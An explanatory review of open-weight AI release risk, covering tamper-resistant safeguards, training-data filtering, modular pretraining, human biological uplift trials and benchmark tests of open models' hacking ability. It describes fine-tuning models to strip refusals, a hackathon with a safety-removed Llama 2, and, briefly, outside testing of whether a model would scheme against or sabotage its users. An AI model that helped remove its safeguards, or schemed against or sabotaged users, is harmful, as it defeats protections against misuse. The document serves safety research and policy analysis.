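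Before publishing a model's weights, a developer can at least use the other safeguards it would then give up. It might offer the model through its own service and study how people misuse it.

### Training models to resist tampering

Researchers have tried to make safeguards that last. Some use "unlearning", further training meant to suppress dangerous knowledge in a finished model. Others simulate tampering during training so that the safeguards adapt to it. A third technique, circuit breaking, scrambles the model's internal processing of dangerous subjects.

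Researchers usually measure a safeguard by how many fine-tuning steps (updates to the weights) it withstands. Ordinary safety training and unlearning fail within dozens of steps. Developers often report that their new defenses withstand fine-tuning on thousands of examples or more, but Casper and colleagues found that the best held for only several hundred steps when other researchers tested them. The few that lasted longer tended to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

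One reason may be that each method trains the model against a narrow range of tampering, so other kinds can still work. Casper and colleagues also suspect that training may be unable to thoroughly remove knowledge a model already has. They question how useful it is to measure resistance in fine-tuning steps, since someone who can fine-tune a model for a hundred steps can usually continue for thousands.

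O'Brien and colleagues tried teaching a model false information instead. They had another AI model introduce errors into scientific papers on dangerous biology, then mixed the altered papers into the training data. They expected this to bury the true facts, but it gave no clear benefit and often raised the model's scores on the subject. They suspect that even the false papers made the model familiar enough with the vocabulary to guess better.

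### Leaving the knowledge out

In the main experiment in *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues, from AISI and the nonprofit research group EleutherAI, trained several models from scratch. The models were identical except that some were not trained on biology texts that might help someone make a weapon. The researchers reasoned that a model would be much harder to turn to harmful use if it had never learned the dangerous material.

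To find those texts, they compiled a list of terms from about 24,000 scientific documents and searched the training data for those terms. In the main phase of training, the filter removed every document that contained enough of the terms to be suspect, roughly 8 percent of the total. A final, shorter phase used more specialized text, and a strict version of the filter removed 9 percent of its documents. A milder version passed suspect documents to a second program, which cleared the harmless ones and removed the rest, 5 percent of all documents in that phase. The filtering took less than 1 percent of the computing needed for training.

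Each model had 6.9 billion weights and was trained on 550 billion tokens. O'Brien and colleagues tested them with harmless questions about related biology, as a stand-in for knowledge that would be dangerous to test directly. They noticed that always picking the longest of the four answers scored 46 percent on the standard test, compared with 25 percent for chance. So they dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a version in which the model did not see the options side by side. On that version the filtered models did no better than chance, though they did about as well as the unfiltered model in other subjects.

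The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of text about the missing subjects, more than ten times as much as the best defenses added after training withstood. Harmless fine-tuning did not restore the knowledge either, though it quickly defeated circuit breaking.

This is the best result so far for a safeguard that has to survive release, but O'Brien and colleagues do not consider 10,000 steps a large number in absolute terms. They put more hope in good training data being hard to obtain. The harmless documents and questions they used had cost other researchers more than $200,000 to prepare, and dangerous material should be harder to assemble. Nobody has established how much of it an attacker would need.

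Filtering also fails when the user supplies the missing knowledge. The filtered models performed well when given a passage that contained the answer. Adding circuit breaking helped, but no combination of defenses withstood both fine-tuning and supplied text. O'Brien and colleagues argue that somebody who can find the passage can also read it, so the model may add little. This version of the marginal-risk argument is plausible for simple questions. For harder tasks, the added risk depends largely on whether a filtered model with a search engine can perform as well as an unfiltered one. Casper and colleagues say nobody has directly tested this in large models.

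Filtering training data seems to keep knowledge out of a model but not to prevent bad behavior. When other researchers removed toxic text from training data, the resulting models were sometimes easier to provoke into behaving badly. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that this is because explaining a laboratory technique requires precise facts that only a few documents contain, whereas a model can be abusive without any particular knowledge.

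Filtering may prove harder for hacking than for biology. Much of what a programmer needs to know to repair a flaw also helps an attacker exploit it, and it is unclear whether filtering can remove one use and keep the other. Some results from commercial models are also discouraging. For example, the filtering that OpenAI examined in its worst-case tests of gpt-oss proved ineffective. Casper and colleagues think success may depend on the details, but developers rarely publish how much they filtered or how. Their favorable view of filtering is also not independent, since the first two authors on their paper were the two lead authors on *Deep Ignorance*.

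A larger model might learn the forbidden subject from the little text that the filter missed. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on English text, but the model picked up some French from stray phrases in English documents. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) therefore removed individual tokens instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject, and tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping the rest of biology.

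Their filter worked better as models grew from 61 million to 1.8 billion weights. At the largest size, an unfiltered model needed only about one seven-thousandth of the computing to match the filtered model at predicting medical text, compared with about one-thirtieth when they removed whole documents instead. The largest filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions.

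Rathi and Radford also addressed the worry that a model trained without dangerous material cannot recognize and refuse requests about it. Their token-filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than the unfiltered one did. These results are encouraging, but the models were far smaller than those that companies now release.

### Knowledge in removable parts

Filtering takes knowledge away from everyone, including the virologist who needs it to develop a vaccine. A developer could train one model with the virology and one without, but training a leading model twice is too expensive. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) propose a way to get both versions from a single training run in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*. Most of them work at the company AE Studio, which did the research with Anthropic.

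They add small groups of artificial neurons, or modules, to each layer of the network, with one module for each sensitive subject. If *x* is what enters the layer, and there are four such subjects, the layer computes

core(*x*) + m₁E₁(*x*) + m₂E₂(*x*) + m₃E₃(*x*) + m₄E₄(*x*)

where the core handles general knowledge, each E is a module, and each m is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off. When training reaches a text on virology, the program always updates the virology module but updates the core only some of the time. Knowledge of virology therefore collects in its module, and the developer can later delete it. Four modules allow 16 combinations.

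Roland and colleagues score a model by finding the point in an ordinary model's training when it predicted the same text equally well. A score of 1 matches the fully trained ordinary model, and 0.5 matches that model halfway through training. In a small test with children's stories, the modular model scored 0.95 on the sensitive topics it was meant to keep, while separately filtered models scored 0.96. On one topic it was meant to lose, the modular model scored 0.61 and the filtered model scored 0.65. Neither score falls to zero because general skill with language helps a model predict any text.

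A larger model, with 800 million weights, learned virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language in separate modules. Deleting a module worked about as well as filtering the training data, and better than filtering when half of the data had no subject labels. In that case, the modular model scored 0.60 on deleted subjects and the filtered models scored 0.85, where lower is better. The filtered models learned from every sensitive text that lacked a label, while much of what the modular model learned from such texts still seems to have gone into the right module. This could matter in practice, because nobody can label trillions of tokens perfectly.

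As the models grew from 50 million to 5 billion weights, those with a module deleted also fell further behind an ordinary model on the missing subject. But Roland and colleagues acknowledge that, in absolute terms, the bigger models were still better than the smaller ones at the subjects they had supposedly lost. A decision about release depends on absolute ability, because an attacker can use whatever ability the model has, even if an unrestricted model would have more.

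The evidence on tampering is also thinner than in *Deep Ignorance*. Deletion resisted fine-tuning about as well as filtering did, but Roland and colleagues fine-tuned on only about half a million tokens per subject, compared with some 300 million in the earlier study. They measured how well the models predicted text, not whether they could carry out a dangerous task, and did not test how well the modules work once a developer turns the model into a chatbot. Anthropic calls the results preliminary in *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, and it has not used the method in any of its production models.

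If the method proves reliable, a developer could serve the complete model to vetted laboratories and publish the weights without the dangerous modules. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has cited the method as potentially promising for open-weight models. The method would not help with abilities too entangled with general knowledge to separate, which may include hacking.

### Judging a release by what the model can do

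Critics of openness argued that testing how often a model refuses tells developers little about what attackers will be able to do with it, because people can remove the refusals. They concluded that developers should instead measure what the model can do without its safeguards, and decide whether to release it on that basis. *Beyond the Binary* accordingly ties the risks of open weights mainly to the capabilities of the most advanced models.

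Some developers of open-weight models reason in the same way. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) lists "What happens if guardrails are removed?" among the questions to answer before a release. The company fine-tuned its model Inkling to find the model's worst-case abilities, and concluded that publishing it was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. It regards removing dangerous knowledge as an open research question. Filtering and modular training suit this approach because they are meant to change what the model can do, and testers can check whether they have.

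Defenders of openness reply that closed models' safeguards fail too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a project that collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models, and says that attackers still succeed at a high rate despite improved defenses. Henderson and colleagues found that when developers of closed models let customers fine-tune them through the developers' own services, customers can remove the models' refusals as easily and cheaply as they can with an open-weight model. They advised policymakers to pay less attention to the distinction between open and closed models. Thieves might also steal a closed model's weights, although the report identifies no publicly confirmed case as of December 2025.

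The reply is correct about refusals, and it refutes any argument that a closed model is safe because it usually refuses. It does less to justify releasing a dangerous model, because a closed developer that discovers an attack can block it, ban the attacker or stop offering fine-tuning. Henderson and colleagues accept that closed models may prove easier to protect in future. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), which argues against restricting access, grants that people can cheaply remove a model's guardrails, and values them as one layer of protection among several. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for tools to trace harmful models in circulation, because prevention alone is not enough once weights are public.

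If anything, the critics' inference also applies to closed models, because safeguards on those models have failed. Developers of closed models should also have to show what a model could do for someone who gets past its refusals, and then how much the remaining safeguards reduce the danger.

But the inference does not support a general ban on open weights. Removing refusals does not make a model more dangerous if it has no dangerous abilities, so the possibility of removal gives critics who judge releases by ability no reason to oppose publishing such a model. These critics need to know how capable a model must be before it meaningfully helps people who would misuse it.

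## Trials of biological uplift with human participants

Uplift is how much better people perform a task with an AI model than similar people do without one. Researchers measure it in trials with volunteers. The trials most relevant to the dispute over open weights concern biology, because a successful biological attack could spread far beyond its first victims.

Volunteers in a biological uplift trial attempt a task that stands in for part of an attack, such as writing a plan or carrying out a laboratory procedure. Researchers randomly assign them to two groups. The control group can use only the internet, and the other group can also use an AI model. Specialists score the results, ideally without knowing who had the model. The uplift is the difference between the two groups' scores.

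Participants are assigned to groups at random because people who choose to use a model may also be more motivated or better at research. The control group shows how much participants can do without the model, so the trial directly measures marginal risk, at least for the task tested.

### A hackathon without a control group

Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023), in *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access*, described a short event at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They asked 17 people, from complete beginners to graduate students in biology, to pose as terrorists and find out how to obtain a dangerous virus. The participants put openly malicious requests to Meta's own chat version of Llama 2 and to a version that outside developers had fine-tuned to ignore its safety training. The largest Llama 2 model was then the biggest open-weight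 model.

Gopal and colleagues chose the malicious wording to imitate a future model with nearly perfect safeguards. Meta's version refused almost all such requests, while the altered version nearly always tried to help. No participant gathered all the necessary information in the one to three hours available, though one came very close. All but one participant reported that the altered version was much more helpful.

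These results do not show how much the models helped, because participants could also search the web and no comparison group worked with the internet alone. Some of the participants' progress may have come from ordinary searching.

Gopal and colleagues anticipated this objection. They argued that a model makes the information easier to find and understand, even if it is available elsewhere, and that people are more likely to attempt what looks easy. This argument is reasonable, but they could have tested it with a control group given three hours and a search engine.

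### Two null results in January 2024

Two trials with control groups appeared in the same month. Neither found a statistically significant difference between people with and without a model.

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) reported a trial by the US research institute RAND. Twelve three-person teams each planned an attack on paper for one of four fictional groups of attackers. For each group, one team had only the internet, and two also had one of two unnamed models from the summer of 2023. The teams had seven weeks, and each member could spend up to 80 hours on the plan.

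Four experts in biology and four in security rated the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). RAND combined the biological score *b* and the operational score *o* into a viability score, √(*b* × *o*). Plans that are strong in only one respect score lower under this formula than under an ordinary average. For example, a plan that scores 9 for operations and 1 for biology gets a 3 instead of a 5.

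The teams with a model averaged 3.30, and the internet-only teams averaged 3.52. If the models had no effect, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 64 percent of the time. The experts judged none of the plans satisfactory.

RAND had only four teams in the control group, so it could have missed a real effect. The published scores give a 95 percent confidence interval of about −1.2 to +0.8 points, which is the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data. Even with a 0.8-point gain, the average score would have risen only from 3.5 to 4.3, still in the range RAND labeled "problematic".

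A team's membership seemed to matter more than its access to a model. RAND added three teams outside the main comparison, all with access to a model. Two had operational experience but little knowledge of biology or AI, and their plans ranked last and third from last among the 15. The third, whose members were skilled at getting around safeguards, scored highest. Mouton and colleagues examined its records and attributed the biological part of its plan mainly to careful reading of academic papers.

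One of RAND's models also refused many detailed questions, so its users went back to Google. This means RAND tested the models with their safeguards in place. That approach is suitable for assessing a closed model, but it may understate how much an open-weight model could help after someone removes its refusals.

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a trial with 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group had only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4, a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind chatbots. The biologists who were given GPT-4 used a special version that did not refuse dangerous questions, while the students used the standard one. Everyone completed five written research tasks, and graders scored the answers without knowing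 who had used the model.

GPT-4 raised the biologists' average accuracy by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25. The biologists had both more expertise and the more compliant model, so the trial cannot show which of the two explains their larger gain.

Neither increase was statistically significant after OpenAI adjusted for the number of comparisons. Testing more differences makes it more likely that one will look significant by chance, so researchers set a stricter standard for each. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had tested only that measure. The trial is therefore weak evidence that GPT-4 gave no help. OpenAI concluded that the model provided at most a mild uplift.

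The trial also bears on Gopal and colleagues' argument about ease. OpenAI found no evidence that GPT-4 saved participants time, and those who had it did not rate the tasks as significantly easier. OpenAI also found that step-by-step information was easier to find online than it had expected.

OpenAI objected to relying on statistical significance at all, because the usual tests guard against false alarms, and in a warning system a missed danger may do far more harm than a false alarm. But nobody had agreed how large an increase in accuracy would be dangerous. OpenAI treated a score of 8 out of 10 as concerning but said the field needed more research on where to set such a threshold.

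RAND concluded in announcing its results that language models do not increase the risk of a biological attack by a non-state group. Walsh (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, thought this might be an overstatement, since RAND had studied only planning. OpenAI acknowledged a similar limit in its own trial, which tested access to information and not the physical work of making a weapon. If that work is the main obstacle, even a clear improvement in written plans would be a poor measure of the danger.

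Some people who had worried about AI and biology took the null result seriously. A member of the Effective Altruism Forum, where many such people write, publicized it in *RAND report finds no effect of current LLMs on viability of*, partly to balance warnings the writer had shared earlier. Mouton and colleagues cautioned that they had not measured how far the models were from being useful to an attacker, so a later model might become useful without much warning.

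### Anthropic's planning trials

In 2025 Anthropic ran a similar planning exercise before releasing Claude Opus 4, a closed model. Participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, using either the internet alone or the internet and a version of Claude without safeguards. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), each group had 8 to 10 people, and the consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans.

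Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) reports that participants with Claude scored much higher and made substantially fewer critical mistakes than those without it, especially when they used Opus 4. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan told TIME that Opus 4 had outperformed earlier models (*New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*).

Anthropic contrasted this with RAND's null result and attributed the difference to progress in models since 2023. Models had certainly improved, but one of RAND's refused many detailed questions, whereas Anthropic's participants used a version of Claude without safeguards. Some of the apparent progress may therefore reflect the missing safeguards. In groups of 8 to 10, a few unusually able people can also shift the average.

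The result led Anthropic to release Opus 4 under stricter protections, including filters that block a narrow range of biological information. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* explains that these were a precaution, because the company had not yet determined whether the model needed them but could no longer rule it out. Anthropic could rely on such filters because the model was closed.

Others disagreed about how much such tests prove. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025), published by RAND, argued that existing models could already guide motivated users to develop biological weapons. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, by the research group Epoch AI, found no strong evidence that models enable amateurs to make such weapons, largely because the existing tests reveal so little. Epoch AI thought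 that answering skeptics, who point to the physical obstacles to making a weapon, would probably require trials of physical work.

Anthropic had already run a small trial in 2024, in which eight people carried out basic laboratory procedures with or without Claude. Anthropic saw no uplift, but the people without Claude also did surprisingly well. Their performance gave Anthropic some reason to doubt that practical skill is as large an obstacle as skeptics suppose, and the company helped pay for a much larger trial.

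### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest laboratory trial so far. From June to August 2025, 153 people worked in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for up to 39 sessions of four hours each. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks' experience of the main techniques. They attempted five tasks that together model a potentially dangerous procedure. The organizers gave them goals and safety training but no instructions, so they had to work out the methods and choose the materials themselves.

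The trial randomly assigned 76 people to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally screen for dangerous requests. The organizers blocked AI tools for the control group and barred everyone from getting human help. Staff shuffled the two groups' samples together before testing, so the people judging success did not know which group a sample came from.

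The main measure, which Hong and colleagues chose in advance, was whether a person completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 percent). The risk ratio, which is the first rate divided by the second, is 0.79. A risk ratio of 1 would mean the models made no difference, and 2 would mean they doubled the chance of success.

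The 95 percent confidence interval for this ratio is very wide, from 0.24 to 2.62. The table shows what the control group's success rate would become under several possible effects.

| Possible effect of the models | Success rate with models, if 6.6% succeed without | Inside the interval? |
|---|---|---|
| Cut success to a quarter | 1.6% | Yes |
| No effect | 6.6% | Yes |
| Doubled success | 13.2% | Yes |
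| Raised success 2.5 times | 16.4% | Yes |
| Tripled success | 19.7% | No |
| Raised success fivefold | 32.9% | No |

The trial therefore counts against the idea that mid-2025 models transformed what novices could do in eight weeks. It does not rule out that the models doubled novices' chances of success, or that they reduced them. Hong and colleagues calculated that a trial with so few successes would have had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success. Two more successes in the group with models would have reversed the direction of the result.

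The organizers had planned for much higher success rates, assuming that 18.8 percent of people would finish without a model and 40.4 percent with one. In a companion study, biologists and experienced forecasters predicted 12 and 27 percent. Both predictions were also far too high. But they imply that a model makes success a little more than twice as likely, and the forecasters may have been right about that, because the trial cannot exclude a ratio of that size.

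Other measures slightly favored the group with models. In one of the five tasks, 68.8 percent of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent without, and they took about six days less on average. That difference just missed statistical significance, although it was significant among people who attended nearly every session. Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the group with models had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

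Hong and colleagues also combined results from all the tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI would make success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62 and about an 86 percent chance of some benefit. This estimate uses more of the data than the main measure, but they chose the analysis after seeing that few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than a planned test. AI most likely provided a modest benefit, but it may have provided none.

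The trial was also easier than a real attempt in some ways, because participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory, or combine the separate tasks into a complete project. In other ways it was harder, because they could not study at home, had only four hours of training in using models, and used models that are now more than a year old. For these reasons, Hong and colleagues warned against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

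### Why written tasks show more uplift

In the same month, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reported a far larger effect on computer-based tasks. Its 57 novices worked on problems from eight sets of biology questions and exercises, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Some had only the internet, while others could also choose among leading models from 2025.

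The models raised accuracy from about 5 percent to more than 17 percent, roughly three and a half times the original. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is an odds ratio, which compares the ratio of correct to incorrect answers with and without the models. Its 95 percent confidence interval is 2.63 to 6.87, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the effect.

The design was less rigorous than the laboratory trial's. Ten people without a scientific background answered most kinds of question, alternating between working with models and without them. This lets researchers compare each person's performance in the two conditions, but the results for those questions depend on only ten people, who always knew whether they had models. The other 47 participants had scientific training and could program, and each usually did one long exercise, either with models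 or without them.

Part of the gap between the two studies comes from what they measured. Zhang and colleagues scored many separate answers, while Hong and colleagues' main measure required a person to succeed at three difficult tasks. A model can help with many steps without changing how many people finish. If it made success 25 percent more likely at one task, as it seemed to in the laboratory, and had no effect on the others, the number of people who finished would rise from five to about six. No trial of this size could detect that difference. The laboratory results look less like a failure when measured by the steps people completed.

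Laboratory work also differs from a written test, where a novice can submit a model's answer without understanding it. Many of Zhang and colleagues' participants would have scored higher by doing so, since the models often did better alone than with a novice's help. In a laboratory, a novice still has to handle the equipment, notice when something looks wrong and work out why. Much of this is tacit knowledge, which people learn by practice or by watching others and find hard to put into words. Both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

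Novices also struggle to recognize bad advice. For one laboratory task, the models often suggested the wrong materials, and people who used them placed their first orders sooner than the control group but were no more likely to order the right materials. An expert might have caught the errors, so a trial with novices may underestimate what a trained person could do with the same model. Better use of the models might also have helped, since 40 percent of participants with access never uploaded a picture of their work. But in the one task where Hong and colleagues checked, those who used the models most did no better.

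In one of Zhang and colleagues' written exercises, everyone first received the scientific paper that contained the key method. People with models then scored 0.53 on average and those without scored 0.58, which is not a meaningful difference. Zhang and colleagues think that handing out the paper turned a search for information into a reading exercise. If so, models help novices with written work most when the difficulty lies in finding the right source. This evidence is weak, however, because some models refused parts of the exercise and the organizers accidentally left out a section of the instructions.

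The laboratory trial also weakens the case for using participants' opinions as evidence. Between the second and eighth weeks, participants without models became more convinced that a model would have helped them, while those with models became less convinced that the models were helping. Participants in the 2023 hackathon praised the altered Llama 2 after a few hours and had no chance to test whether its advice worked.

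Later models may narrow the gap between written and practical results. In 2026 Anthropic reported a trial in which biologists with doctorates wrote plans with help from Claude Mythos Preview. The model improved their plans significantly, but graders considered no plan fully workable. The trial was another written exercise, so it does not show how much a 2026 model would help in a laboratory.

### From closed models to open weights

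Only Gopal and colleagues built their exercise around a model that anyone could download. The later trials mainly used closed models, and RAND did not name the two it tested. These trials can still indicate what open-weight models will do, because a closed model tested without its safeguards resembles an equally capable open-weight model whose refusals have been removed. Once open-weight models match the closed models of mid-2025, Hong and colleagues' results will describe roughly what a novice could do with a downloaded model.

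These trials do not isolate the effect of publishing weights. To do that, researchers would need three groups: one with the internet alone, one with a closed model with working safeguards, and one with an open-weight model that no longer refuses. The difference between the last two would show what openness adds. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that this difference may have been small in 2025, because nearly 90 percent of their participants with models reported no difficulty with the safeguards. Some of RAND's teams and OpenAI's students had more trouble, and closed developers have since added filters. The difference therefore depends on how good those filters are at the time.

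Developers of open-weight models have published few uplift trials. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute listed a trial for Anthropic but none for six other developers, including Meta, DeepSeek and Zhipu AI, all three of which publish weights. The list also shows none for OpenAI, which ran one in 2024, so it seems to cover only newer models. Even so, the best evidence about what open-weight models might enable comes mostly from companies that keep their strongest models closed and from researchers who test those models.

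The null results of 2024 made it harder to argue that the models of that time were too dangerous to publish, but they did not refute critics who were worried about later models. Gopal and colleagues had written in 2023 that unrestricted access to existing models arguably did not yet do more harm than good, but that access to future models would. A trial of GPT-4 could not settle that prediction, and the results from 2025 models are too mixed to settle it.

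Zhang and colleagues concluded from their positive result that governments and developers should either show that a model does not make dangerous biology much easier or add much stronger safeguards before releasing it widely. Supporters of openness can object that success on written questions is a poor reason to demand such proof, because the models made little difference to finishing the laboratory work. If policymakers accept the demand, it would burden developers of open-weight models most, because they would have to show that the model itself gives little help.

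## Tests of what open-weight models can do

Uplift trials take weeks and need many volunteers, so developers and governments more often test a model without human participants. They give it a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and compare its score with those of other models or human experts. Benchmark scores don't measure whether a person would succeed with the model's help. But a developer can run a benchmark before publishing the weights, and other people can repeat it on every new model to track how quickly open-weight models improve.

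### The worst case for gpt-oss

OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b and a smaller model in August 2025. Before the release, it tested gpt-oss-120b along with private versions that it had made as dangerous as it could in biology and hacking. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes these tests, which OpenAI ran because it rejected the usual practice of judging such a release by how often the model refuses unsafe requests.

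The study assumed an attacker with technical expertise and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, but without the means to train such a model from scratch. OpenAI wanted to know whether this attacker could raise the model to "High", a capability threshold in the company's safety policy. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat beyond what they could get without it. OpenAI had judged its closed model o3 to be below High in both subjects, so o3 was a useful point of comparison.

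Scores on one biology test depended heavily on which version of the model was tested. The written questions covered the stages of creating a biological threat, and human experts score roughly 20 percent on them. The released model scored zero because it refused to answer. The altered version beat the experts, though it was still worse than them at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols.

The altered model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology benchmarks and did worse on the other three. On four more tests, which OpenAI ran with the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, the two models performed about equally.

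OpenAI also compared the altered gpt-oss with DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, three open-weight models from Chinese developers. The altered gpt-oss was generally the strongest, but usually by a small margin. It matched Kimi K2 on practical laboratory knowledge and was slightly ahead of DeepSeek's model on protocols. It had a clear lead only on a new benchmark for diagnosing what had gone wrong in unpublished laboratory procedures.

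OpenAI had not altered the three competitors in the same way, so it probably underestimated their worst case. That error would make gpt-oss look like a bigger advance than it was, so it does not undermine OpenAI's case for releasing the model.

The extra training made little difference in hacking. In OpenAI's tests, the altered model still scored below o3 on capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver breaks into a program to find a hidden piece of text. OpenAI also used five cyber ranges, simulated computer networks that a model must attack by itself. No model, including o3, completed any of them without hints. The failures mostly came from general weaknesses. For example, gpt-oss wasted time on slow commands and abandoned promising approaches too soon.

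An attacker can compensate for an unreliable model by trying again. OpenAI estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional-level challenge to solve three quarters of them. That may be practical for someone privately searching published code for flaws, but hundreds of failed attempts on a live system would probably attract attention.

OpenAI based its decision to release the model partly on these results. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the altered model did not reach High in either subject. The results also supported a separate argument about marginal risk, because another open-weight model already scored about as well as gpt-oss on most of the biology tests.

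In the OpenAI study that helped to justify the release, Wallace and colleagues conceded that releasing the model might add a small amount of new biological capability. They also acknowledged the problem of accumulating risk by advising developers not to rely on marginal risk alone.

The study's weakest claim is that it found the worst case. Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that their training data were limited, their tools were simple and many results were noisy. People who download the model can keep improving on OpenAI's attempt for years, using techniques that did not exist in 2025. The study is still far more informative than a refusal rate. Its comparison with o3 also left some room for error in biology, because o3 was below the threshold.

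### Inkling and a rising baseline

Thinking Machines tested Inkling and a smaller version, Inkling-Small, in a similar way in July 2026. It estimated their worst-case abilities, and tested what they knew about weapons and hacking and whether they could apply that knowledge in realistic settings. It also gave four outside organizations early access. Scale AI looked for general misuse, Handshake AI for harm to vulnerable users, and FAR.AI for dangerous abilities in hacking and weapons. Apollo Research examined whether the model would scheme against its users or sabotage their work.

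In Thinking Machines' own tests, both models performed much like other open-weight models. The company did not consider that enough to approve a release, and also asked whether Inkling's ability to handle images and sound, or the ease of customizing it, would make existing dangerous abilities easier to use. This is a sensible question because two models with the same score may differ in how much skill an attacker needs to use them.

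The release decision nevertheless depended mainly on a comparison with open-weight models that people could already download. In August 2025, those were models such as DeepSeek R1-0528. By the time Thinking Machines published its assessment, they included Z.AI's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, which was much better at hacking. A model that added nothing to the risk in July 2026 might have added a great deal a year earlier, so the similar conclusions OpenAI and Thinking Machines reached do not mean their models were equally safe.

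### How researchers compute the lag

The baseline rises as open-weight models catch up with closed ones. Researchers usually measure this by the lag, which is how much later an open-weight model came out than the first closed model that scored at least as well on the same test.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used an index of general ability to measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. The weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, became public on November 4, 2026. The first public closed model to reach its score, Claude Fable 5.1, had come out 64 days earlier, which is the lag at release.

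By December 3 no open-weight model had beaten Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Raschka put the lag at 93 days. That figure is the age of the best ability that anyone can download, so it grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. The 64 days are how long open-weight developers took to catch up.

Raschka's older figures rise and fall without a clear trend. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when it came out, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 and Kimi K3 was 95. Amazon Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175 days behind on December 1, 2026.

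CAISI uses a statistical method that combines many benchmarks. It borrows item response theory from educational testing, where examiners estimate the ability of students and the difficulty of questions at the same time. If a model has ability θ and a task has difficulty δ, the model's chance of solving the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, then compares each model's ability with the progress of leading American models over time.

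In April 2026, CAISI gave DeepSeek V4 Pro a score of 800 and the closed model GPT-5.5 a score of 1,260. Every 200-point increase on this scale triples the odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5's odds were more than twelve times as high. CAISI estimated that DeepSeek's model was about eight months behind.

### Government tests of hacking

In July 2026 AISI published its first estimate of the lag in hacking. It gave each model five attempts at 70 short tasks, in areas such as cryptography and finding software flaws. Eighteen suited people with technical training but little security experience. Another 25 called for about one to three years' experience, 19 for three to ten years, and eight for more than ten.

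At all four levels of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the best closed models from four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

AISI also tested the models on a cyber range called "The Last Ones", which represents a company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten attempts, GLM-5.2 got about as far on average as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. It kept pace with the newer Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been a leading model for hacking.

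AISI's estimate of four to seven months combines a shorter lag on brief tasks with a longer one on sustained attacks. AISI considers the evidence for the longer lag weaker because it has few cyber ranges to test on. Its internal tests had shown a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

The open-weight models were also cheaper to run. At the developers' advertised prices, a full-length attempt at the range cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. For the price of one attempt with Opus, an attacker could make about 71 with DeepSeek's model. The extra attempts help only if the model has some chance of succeeding, not if it always stalls at the same step.

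The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared a week after Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 and shortly before the weights were due. On the same range, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed all 32 steps in one of its ten attempts. Four closed models had already completed the range, the two most reliable in six and seven of ten attempts.

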